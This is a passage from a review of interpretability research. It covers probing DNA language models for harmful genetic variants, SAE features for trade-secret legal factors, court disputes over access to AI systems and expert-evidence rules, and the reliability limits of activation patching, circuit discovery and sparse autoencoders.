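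Goodfire acknowledges that these probes can only identify mechanisms that are already known. The tool may help doctors interpret a variant, but it can't provide the new concepts that the partnership set out to find. Goodfire suggests that SAEs could provide these.

### How hard was the test?

An AUROC of 0.997 is almost perfect, but a test on variants from the whole genome is easier than it sounds. Harmful variants are concentrated in the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and harmless ones in the parts that don't, as *Disease-Specific Prediction of Missense Variant Pathogenicity with DNA Language Models* points out. Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful variants and 10 per cent of harmless ones were in coding DNA. A program that checked only whether a variant was in coding DNA would then score

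$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

without knowing anything about the variant itself. The first term counts the pairs it gets right, and the second gives half credit for ties. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, evaluated leading models of this kind and found that such differences do inflate their reported performance. Goodfire partly answers the objection by also comparing the models within each type of variant, where it again reports the best results.

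A probe can also do well just by recognising the gene, because in some genes most of the recorded variants are harmful. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by a Goodfire researcher with the username ching-goodfire, describes a sister system that uses a protein model. To guard against this shortcut, the researcher tested the system only on proteins unrelated to any in the training data, and it scored 0.948. On an earlier benchmark that kept training and test genes apart, AlphaMissense scored 0.963, higher than any of the newly trained probes, including some on Evo 2. The researcher concludes that the probes are "competitive with" the established tools and should not be called better.

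Performance varied a lot between proteins, despite the overall AUROC of 0.948. Among 161 proteins with enough variants to judge, 19 had an AUROC below 0.8. At the usual cut-off, the system missed 14.6 per cent of harmful variants and wrongly flagged 8.7 per cent of harmless ones, which would be too many errors for a diagnosis.

Outsiders can check the Mayo Clinic results because Goodfire has released its scores for all 4.2 million variants in a dataset, *EVEE* (2026), which also contains scores from several rival tools. The method has also spread to plant research, where *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* adapts the probe to find harmful variants in melons.

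### A good prediction with a doubtful explanation

Biologists can check a model's findings by recruiting new patients or editing a stretch of DNA and seeing what happens. For four genes linked to cancer or high cholesterol, Goodfire compared its probe's scores with data from laboratories that had made large numbers of variants and measured their effects. These measurements don't depend on the opinions of the people who labelled ClinVar. Language models rarely allow such checks. Nobody can look up whether feature 471 in a Gemma model really means credit risk, so researchers have to rely on a person's judgement or another model's.

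But this tests the prediction without testing the written explanation. If the explanation is that a variant causes harm through faulty splicing, a laboratory could check whether the variant changes how the cell splices its RNA. Goodfire says experimental validation is the next step but has not reported any.

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to survey 3,575 studies that applied interpretability methods in genomics. Only 2.81 per cent, or about 100 studies, tested their interpretations with laboratory experiments. Nearly half relied on researchers judging by eye whether the results seemed right. In 86 per cent, the researchers used a single method, and most studies reported one to three successes without mentioning failures.

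To see whether this matters, Zhou and colleagues trained three DNA models to predict where five proteins attach to the genome, which all three learned to do reasonably well. The team then used five methods to score how much each letter of DNA mattered to a prediction, and compared the top-scoring stretch with the binding site identified in experiments. None of the methods was patching or an SAE, but one, integrated gradients, is related to the gradient step in the Alzheimer's study. The typical overlap was more than half for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, but close to zero with every method for two others, SP1 and TBP.

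A method might miss the binding site because it misreads the model, or because the model predicts from something else, such as the general mix of letters nearby. In the second case, the explanation would be true of the model but useless to a biologist. Deleting the top-scoring letters helps to tell these cases apart, because the prediction should drop sharply if the model depended on them. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction barely changed, so the methods had apparently found neither the binding site nor whatever the models were using.

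The Alzheimer's study leaves the opposite gap. If the eleven measures hold up in more people, fragment length will be a real marker of the disease, but that won't show that Pleiades relies on it. The researchers apparently trained the simple classifier on the diagnoses, not on Pleiades' outputs, so it could succeed even if Pleiades doesn't use fragment length. They could test whether it does by altering only the fragment lengths that Pleiades receives and seeing whether its diagnoses change.

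For genetic variants, ching-goodfire reports that the disruption profile, which helps explain a prediction, is "not the thing that makes the prediction accurate". With an earlier protein model, the profile alone predicted which variants were harmful with an AUROC of at most 0.669. A simple score from the same family of models, based on how probable the altered protein was, reached 0.873. Adding the whole profile to that score raised the AUROC only to 0.879.

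## Interpretability in legal work and in court

Legal researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what language models pick up from the facts of a dispute. These researchers can choose their own test and publish the result. A lawyer who wants to show a judge that a company's model discriminated has a harder job, because the company usually controls the model and can hire experts to challenge what the lawyer's side finds in it.

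### Twenty-six factors in trade-secret disputes

Lawyers often argue by comparing a new dispute with decided cases and pointing to the facts that affected the outcome. Researchers in AI and law have long tried to encode such facts for programs to use. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in a 1991 book, compared trade-secret disputes in this way, and a later system called CATO sorted the recurring fact patterns into 26 factors, each favouring one side. For example, a signed non-disclosure agreement helps the plaintiff, while a failure to take security measures helps the defendant.

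*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) searched for all 26 factors inside three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B), using SAEs from the free Qwen Scope and Gemma Scope collections. Experts had defined the factors decades earlier, so the study didn't need a language model to infer what a feature meant, unlike most of the medical imaging studies.

Real cases usually involve several factors at once. To study one at a time, Zhang and Ashley had a Tencent model write passages of two to four sentences, such as one in which a biotech company leaves its specifications on an unprotected shared drive. A DeepSeek model labelled each passage against all 26 definitions, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages that expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. A human audit of 220 passages, done with the models'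 labels hidden, matched 217 of the labels. This is good evidence that most of the labels are right, but the audit covered only eight passages per factor, and it doesn't show that the passages resemble the record of a real case.

The models read each passage, and the researchers averaged the activations over its tokens at three layers. Probes on the full activations detected every factor almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at the best layer. For each factor, the researchers then selected the SAE feature that best separated the training passages and tested it on held-out passages. These features scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at each factor's best layer. Deception by the defendant was the easiest factor to detect in all three models, and use of restricted materials was the hardest.

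A comparison at each model's middle layer, averaged over the 26 factors, shows how much the choice of feature matters:

| Model | Five random features | Best single feature | Best five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

The best-layer scores are slightly inflated because Zhang and Ashley used the test passages to pick the layer. The bias is probably small, since the next-best layer typically scored only about 0.01 lower.

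### Near-perfect scores from word counts

Zhang and Ashley also tried a classifier that does not use the language models, and it too was nearly perfect. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to the rarer ones.

The paper's sample passages suggest why. Four of them express the "no security measures" factor, with different companies, industries and kinds of information, but three of those four describe a shared drive with no access controls. A program could get all three right by looking for that phrase, without representing anything about the parties' obligations to each other. The same Tencent model generated most of the training and test passages, so both sets share its typical wording. Some passages with a factor also differ in length from those without it.

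A probe or an SAE feature could be detecting the same wording. Zhang and Ashley accept this for the probes, and write that the result doesn't separate a factor from the words that express it. Finding one SAE feature that can replace many words is a more compact result, but that feature should be compared with the best single word or phrase, and the paper doesn't report how well that would do.

A harder test would use pairs of passages with similar wording but different legal answers. For example, the plaintiff might encrypt its files in one passage, while in the other a supplier encrypts the same files and the plaintiff does nothing. Such passages would be hard to tell apart by word counts, so a feature that still gave the right answer would be tracking something closer to the legal concept. Zhang and Ashley propose passages of this kind for future work, along with tests on full judicial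 opinions, where the parties dispute the facts and the relevant facts may be many pages apart.

The experiment also did not change anything inside the models or have them perform a legal task. The models only processed the passages, and separate classifiers made the classifications. The results therefore do not show that a model would use feature 20148, or any other feature, to decide which side had the better case. Liu and Liu's models could recall a risk disclosure but hardly used it, and the same could easily happen with a non-disclosure agreement.

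A researcher could test whether the model uses this information by asking it which side has the stronger claim, suppressing the feature for non-disclosure agreements, and checking whether the answer moves towards the defendant. Suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength would give a baseline. Zhang and Ashley leave such interventions for later and describe their study as a proof of concept. They conclude only that information about the factors "can be read from" a model's activations.

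### "Could be reverse-engineered" and "was reverse-engineered"

A company that buys a rival's product and takes it apart to learn how it works has generally done nothing wrong, so a defendant who did this has a strong defence in a trade-secret case. The argument that someone could have learned the secret that way is much weaker. It may suggest that the information was not much of a secret, but it doesn't excuse a defendant who copied stolen drawings. CATO therefore has separate factors for information that a competitor could reverse-engineer and information that the defendant did reverse-engineer.

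In Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the study's two Qwen models, feature 20148 in layer 7 is the best feature for both factors, scoring above 0.93 on each.

The scores can be that high because they hardly test the difference. When Zhang and Ashley measured how well the feature detects actual reverse engineering, the passages about possible reverse engineering were among the negative examples. But there were only about 135 of them in a set of roughly 3,800. If the feature could not tell the two apart at all, it would get half credit for those comparisons and lose only

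$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{135}{3{,}800} \approx 0.018$$

from its AUROC. A feature that was blind to the distinction could still score 0.98. The test for possible reverse engineering doesn't help either. It leaves out the passages about actual reverse engineering, and rightly so, because anything that somebody has reverse-engineered was possible to reverse-engineer.

In the other two models, the two factors have separate best features. This is more encouraging, but the same arithmetic applies, so the separate features don't prove that either model distinguishes an act from a possibility. In both models, another pair of factors shares a feature: information available from public sources, and information that the plaintiff itself disclosed in a public forum.

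Zhang and Ashley point out the shared features and suggest checking whether these explain mistakes in a model's case summaries. They could already run a simpler check by taking only the passages about reverse engineering and seeing whether the feature ranks the actual cases above the possible ones.

### Who controls the model in a lawsuit

Anyone can download Qwen or Gemma and examine its activations, but a person who sues over a commercial model usually needs the other side's cooperation or a court order to do the same.

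*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over AI and older automated systems and finds a recurring problem. Courts want a party to show why it needs access to a system before they order any, but often the party can't show this without having already seen the system. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company controls the evidence and can also demand a justification that the other party could give only after seeing that evidence.

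Companies control the model's weights and activations, training data, internal documents and usage logs, as well as the computing power and software to run tests. They also have most of the experts. More access doesn't always let outsiders check a system. When Houston teachers challenged a program that scored their performance, their expert saw part of its source code and still could not reproduce the scores.

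In *Mobley v. Workday*, which was still in progress when Cen and colleagues wrote about it, Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. When his lawyers asked for data from any bias evaluation of one tool, Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to a company fact sheet that mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Mobley's lawyers also asked for records of how other applicants had fared. Workday said that the records belonged to its customers, and the customers referred the lawyers back to Workday.

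### Why courts refused to open TrueAllele

The longest record of rulings on this kind of request comes from criminal cases. The program TrueAllele analyses DNA mixtures and estimates how strongly they point to a suspect. Cen and colleagues count 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a 2015 case, a California appeals court held that the defence had not shown a need for the program's code. A declaration for the defence already showed an understanding of the method, which patents and published articles described. The court also thought expert testimony and peer-reviewed validation studies were enough to judge whether the program was reliable. Much of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who developed the program, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

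Cen and colleagues object that a general description fits many programs. Two teams can follow the same published method but process the data differently or set a different threshold, and the error may be in one of those choices.

A court order in an earlier case had opened the code of FST, a rival to TrueAllele. An audit found that FST left out some of the less informative DNA data, which was not disclosed in its documentation. The omission could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court took this into account and ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The court also noted that Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, had written six of the seven validation studies before it.

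A plaintiff who asked for a language model's weights could expect the developer to raise the objections that succeeded in *Chubbs*, that it has published papers about the model and has tested it. *Pickett* suggests that the best reply is to point to a hidden fault in a similar system. Interpretability research on open models might reveal one. For example, Ahsan and Wallace found a feature linked to Black patients that made a model predict violence, although the model's written explanations never gave race as a reason. A lawyer could cite such a study as grounds for examining a closed model, without offering it as proof of what that model does. It is hard to predict whether a judge would consider the two models similar enough.

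Evidence about outcomes has sometimes made access to a system's internals unnecessary. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 MiDAS cases and found an error rate of 93 per cent. A federal appeals court relied on that figure when it considered whether the state had treated people fairly. The auditor didn't have to explain how the software worked, though no claimant could have carried out a review on that scale.

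Some claims are harder to prove without looking inside the system. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother is suing over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who attempted a dangerous "challenge" after the app recommended videos of it. Cen and colleagues expect the case to depend partly on whether the recommendation system targeted vulnerable children with such videos. Showing this plausibly requires some knowledge of what the system optimises for, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

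### A three-part test for access

Courts now settle these disputes case by case. Cen and colleagues propose a test that draws on existing rules about whether a request for evidence is relevant and proportionate:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the party making it could already prove its claim, or if it could not do so even with everything the developer has.
2. The judge compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of a baseline, which is the least access that would reproduce the basic elements of the claim.
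3. The developer may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, provided that it serves the same purpose and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

In the second step, a request succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{benefit}_{\text{requested}}}{\text{risk}_{\text{requested}}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{risk}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The benefit is what the party would have to spend to recreate the access for itself. The risk is what the developer could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

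Suppose the baseline is permission to send the model questions. Recreating that access would cost the plaintiff $1 million, and the developer's expected loss is $50,000, so the ratio is 20. The plaintiff would rather have the weights, which would cost $100 million to recreate. But sharing them carries a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would cost the developer $1 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. The request fails because its ratio is 5, lower than the baseline's 20.

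Cen and colleagues reach the same conclusion through an example without figures. A publisher sues a developer whose model has reproduced its paywalled articles, and the developer replies that the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language. Cen and colleagues think a request for the weights would probably fail the second step. The publisher could instead compare versions of the model released before and after an article appeared, which requires the old versions but no access to activations. If only the later versions can reproduce the article, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation.

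The weakest part of the test is its measure of benefit, which is the cost of recreating the model. That cost has little to do with how much the model would prove, so the test gives no extra weight to an experiment that could settle the case. Cen and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that nobody can know in advance how likely the evidence is to succeed. The risk figures would also have to come largely from the developer, which has a strong incentive to inflate them.

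The third step looks like the most realistic route to a patching experiment. The plaintiff's expert could run it on the developer's machines and take away the results but not the weights. Such arrangements can still go wrong. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. All the programs and search results stored on one of them then disappeared. The *Times*, which had spent more than 150 hours gathering the evidence, blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the lawyers had used the machine.

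### Frye, Daubert and the stalled Rule 707

Even with full access, a lawyer has to persuade the judge to admit the findings. American judges screen expert evidence before a jury hears it, using one of two main standards.

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court held that the science behind an expert's evidence must have gained general acceptance in its field. Some states, including California and New York, still use versions of this test.

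In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* "general acceptance" test in federal courts with a more flexible inquiry. A judge may consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires that an expert's testimony help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements.

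The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cites two state cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which AI-generated evidence failed the *Frye* test because the courts found that it was not generally accepted. In *Puloka*, a Washington murder case, the defence had used AI to enhance a phone video. In *Weber*, a New York case, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a calculation of damages. A patching result would be evidence about an AI system rather than evidence generated by one, but a *Frye* court would still ask whether the relevant field accepts the method.

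The committee's proposed Rule 707 addresses a different gap. Rule 702 covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output offered without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The first draft, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert.

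Many commenters on the draft thought that phrase was too broad. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that unreliable AI evidence was already a problem, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed the proposal to AI and added a presumption that the party offering the evidence must provide an expert, but decided not to advance the rule. The judiciary's Standing Committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

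Rule 707 is not in force, and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss, among other things, whether the rule is needed. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

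The delay makes little difference to activation patching, because an expert would have to present the result and Rule 702 already covers expert testimony. But the note attached to the revised draft is a useful guide to what judges may ask about AI. It says judges should consider whether someone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce its output, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why it works.

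The note also lists "lack of interpretability of the machine's process" among the reasons for concern. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can instead show reliability through an expert who describes how the developer trained the system and cites validation studies that show a low error rate. A developer with good validation may thus do without interpretability, much as the maker of a medical device can, but interpretability without validation would be much weaker evidence of reliability.

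### How would a patching result fare?

The disputes described here were about source code, data and records, not activations, so the following example is invented. An engineer named Reed sues the maker of a model that decides which applicants get an interview. The judge lets Reed's expert test the model on the company's machines. With her own CV, the logit difference between "interview" and "reject" is −0.4, which means rejection. With a man's name on the same CV it is 0.6. The expert then copies the output of one attention head from the man's run into Reed's, and the difference rises to 0.2:

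$$\frac{0.2 - (-0.4)}{0.6 - (-0.4)} = 0.6$$

The expert wants to testify that the model rejected Reed because she is a woman, and that this head carries the bias.

The first half of that statement doesn't depend on patching, because the expert showed that changing the name changed the decision. Reed's lawyers would want to repeat the test with other names and CVs, in case the effect is specific to one name, but they could do this just by sending the model text. Only the claim about the head depends on patching, and the company's lawyers would concentrate on that claim.

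**Error rate.** The patching score of 0.6 measures an effect, not how often the method misleads. Rerunning the experiment under the same conditions should give almost exactly the same number, so the measurement is hardly in doubt. The likely mistake is inferring "this head carries the bias" from "this head changes the answer". In the Discover study, most of the late heads that seemed to respond to discrimination turned out to handle names.

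To measure an error rate for that step, researchers would need models whose faults they already knew. They could train a hundred models, plant a bias against women in half of them, and have an expert who didn't know which was which look for the heads responsible. Sharma used planted answers to test a method on medical images, so the idea is practical. The result would depend heavily on the procedure. If an expert examined 144 heads and had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one, they would flag about seven harmless heads.

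Courts applying *Daubert* also consider the standards for using a method. Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting a prompt in different ways can identify different attention heads, so two opposing experts could each choose the way that suited their client. An expert who relied on attribution patching alone would be in an even worse position.

Interpretability researchers use activation patching routinely, and nearly all would accept that it measures the effect of overwriting a particular activation on a particular prompt. Far fewer would agree that it reveals the reason for a decision, especially since several explanations can fit the same model. A judge applying the *Frye* test of general acceptance might therefore admit the expert's description of the experiment but exclude the conclusion about bias.

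The answer also depends on whose acceptance counts. If the field includes everyone who uses patching, Reed's lawyers could point to papers from banks and hospitals to show that the method has spread well beyond its inventors. Those papers are weak support because most of them use the method without testing its reliability, so a judge who counted them would be treating wide use as acceptance by scientists who had examined the evidence.

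*Daubert* doesn't list **independent replication** by name, but it bears on whether anyone has tested the method, and the draft note to Rule 707 directly addresses independent evaluation. The company could easily repeat the expert's experiment if it had kept the version of the model that rejected Reed. Companies update and retire models, so her lawyers would need to ask the company early to preserve that version.

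A second expert should use new CVs, because repeating the same run would confirm only the number. The expert should also swap one man's name for another's, to see whether the head responds to sex or to any change of name. This matters because two of the same heads turned up in both the Discover and Barclays patching tests, although only Discover's prompts concerned discrimination. The company's lawyers would surely ask Reed's expert about that overlap.

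A federal judge might still admit the whole statement and let the company challenge it in cross-examination. Even then, a jury would probably find the name swap more persuasive than the attention head.

The company could also offer patching evidence to show that no head that responds to an applicant's sex affects the decision. That evidence would deserve more suspicion. Because a model may have backup heads, failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one. Reed's side also could not check the work without access to the model. The defendant in *Pickett* was in much the same position, since the developer had written most of the studies himself, and the court ordered disclosure so that someone other than the developer could check.

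## How reliable the findings are

There is no agreed error rate for activation patching that a lawyer could look up. Researchers have instead measured how much a result changes when they alter the method, the examples or the random starting point of training. People who helped build or teach the tools ran several of these tests. Most of the tests appeared in 2025 and 2026, when banks and hospitals were publishing their first interpretability studies.

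### Two choices that change a patching result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces a key phrase with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the numbers that represent the phrase. They used both to find the feedforward layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but with replacement the peak was between a half and a fifth as high, and a researcher could easily have overlooked it.

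Noise seems to disrupt the model in ways that no real sentence would. In ordinary John and Mary sentences, the name mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, they give 0.26 to the right name and almost as much, 0.21, to the wrong one. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers, the logit difference recovered completely after replacement but only about halfway after noise. They recommend replacement wherever the prompts allow it.

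The choice of score can also affect which heads a study finds. When the team measured the probability of the right name instead of the logit difference, it missed head 11.10, which suppresses that name. The probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The team flagged a head only if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027, and head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022. The team did find the head using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

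Even with the recommended choices, replacement and the logit difference, patching one head at a time found only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. When the team instead corrupted the other two names in the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three. Researchers who try only one corruption therefore can't know which heads they have missed.

### What a patching result allows a researcher to conclude

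Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploring from confirming. A researcher explores by patching parts of the model one at a time, which produces a hypothesis about the circuit. To confirm it, the researcher overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit, on a wide range of prompts, and checks that the behaviour persists.

A result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Golgoon and colleagues, at Discover, used both replacement and the logit difference, but could not tell whether the model was responding to discrimination or to a woman's name, because no prompt contained one without the other.

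The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damaged the model and made both names equally likely could get a patching score of about one half without restoring any information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the model's score for each name separately, to see whether the right name's score rose or the wrong name's only fell.

They also warn that an activation copied from a late layer of the clean run already includes what all the earlier layers computed, so it can restore the answer even if the late layer itself does little. Bahador's epilepsy study is the extreme case, since patching the final layer there recovered 100 per cent.

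Backup heads cause the opposite problem. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these heads replace about 70 per cent of what a disabled part contributed, so a knockout would show only about 30 per cent of the part's normal contribution.

### When attribution patching gives the wrong answer

Attribution patching adds an error of its own, because it estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. Earlier fixes had looked at the patched part alone. Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term in the standard series for approximating a curve:

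$$\text{corrected effect} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here δ is the change the patch makes to the activation, *g* is the gradient, and *H* holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Suppose a patch moves one activation *a* from 0 to 1, and the output is *a* + *a*². The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1, but the true effect is 2. The second derivative is 2, so the new term adds the missing 1. Real networks have further terms, so the correction is rarely exact.

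The size of the second term relative to the first gives a warning score, which is 1 in this example. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, scores above 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them.

When Zhang and Wang ranked the heads in GPT-2 Small by their true effect, head 4.11, which helps to detect the repeated name, came seventh. It came 27th by attribution patching, so anyone who followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed it because of this error. The correction moved it up to 12th.

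The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

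In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction doubled the error because the patch moved the activations too far for the approximation to hold. Dividing the move into five smaller steps solved that problem. No correction fixed the error in the last row, where it stayed at about half the range. Questions about loans or symptoms draw on stored knowledge, so they may well resemble factual recall more than the name task. For such questions, it is still safest to actually patch the top-ranked parts rather than rely on the approximation.

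### Eighty-five perfect circuits for one small task

Even if a researcher avoids all these errors and finds a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, another circuit might do so equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for the first input without the second, check for the second without the first, and accept either. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, and a mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify those steps.

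The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that got every answer right. For each one, they listed all the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. The subnetworks had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for places in the network where changing an activation had exactly the effect that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions like these are the field's strongest kind of evidence, but here they supported two incompatible accounts of the same network.

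The raw counts probably overstate the disagreement, since two interpretations may differ in only one step. But the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number. This gives some hope for language models, which must fit a great many tasks into one network, but nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check.

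*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two published analyses, from 2023 and 2024, that appeared to give valid explanations of the same model but proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues reply to their own argument that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Other researchers defended one method on these grounds after critics showed that it could misdescribe a model's mechanism. There is a precedent in physics, where the two standard formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

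The reply works for some uses outside AI safety but not for others. A company that wants to adjust how often its model recommends buying shares needs a control that works, and it matters little whether other controls exist. Someone refused a loan wants to know what actually led to the refusal. Two circuits might both reproduce the model's decisions perfectly, even though only one includes a step that depends on the applicant's race. The lender could not use that match to choose between them, and it would have an obvious reason to prefer the circuit without that step.

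Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest ways to choose between rival explanations. A good explanation should predict observations that weren't used to construct it, and it should be hard to adjust when new evidence contradicts it. These criteria are sensible, but most circuit studies don't provide enough evidence to meet them, because showing that a circuit fits the original prompts is an easier test. The criteria may also fail to identify a single best explanation. For example, they would not distinguish between two circuits that behave identically on every input.

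### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers usually find a circuit in a language model from a single set of examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested whether a slightly different set would give the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard used three models and three standard tasks, including the indirect object task. For each, they drew 100 new samples from the original examples, allowing repeats, and reran the whole search on every sample.

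Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap between resamples was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the overlap between resamples is above 0.8, or about 89 shared connections in 100.

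The choice of settings had a much larger effect. A small Llama model had to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. Different choices of two technical settings produced one circuit with 28 connections and another with 10, with only three in common. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the inputs, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy.

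Some of this instability is less alarming than it looks. On the indirect object task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model at least 69 per cent of the time, and such poor explanations might well vary more than good ones. The searches also relied on gradient estimates, which add noise. But when the team measured effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, a typical connection's effect still varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average. A score from four or eight pairs of prompts is therefore a rough estimate even if the researcher computes it exactly.

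### A guarantee of stability

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to make circuit-finding more reliable. The procedure deletes a random subset of the examples, runs any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this many times. A part of the network joins the circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and is ruled out if it is absent from more than that share. The procedure makes no decision about the remaining parts, which also stay out of the circuit.

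The decisions then come with a mathematical guarantee, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. They would be the same for any set of examples that differs from the original by up to *r* additions, deletions or replacements, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and *p* is the chance of deleting each example. The brackets mean rounding down. If each run deletes 90 per cent of the examples and a part needs 95 per cent of the votes, *r* is 5. With half the examples deleted and the same votes, *r* is 0, so a useful guarantee requires each run to work from a small fraction of the data.

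The procedure also improved the circuits. In an image model, the circuit for African crocodiles included a neuron that responded to birds. The procedure removed it, and the circuit's accuracy rose to 94 per cent. On language tasks in GPT-2 Small, certified circuits matched or beat ordinary ones with up to 80 per cent fewer connections.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the examples. It does not apply to a different circuit-finding method, and a circuit that has the guarantee can still be wrong. If every crocodile photograph showed water, for example, a neuron that detects water would win every vote for inclusion in the crocodile circuit. The applied studies would gain a lot from this procedure, but they would still need examples that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it.

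### How many features survive retraining

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar weakness, because training starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting numbers. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best available match in the other, and counted it as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions).

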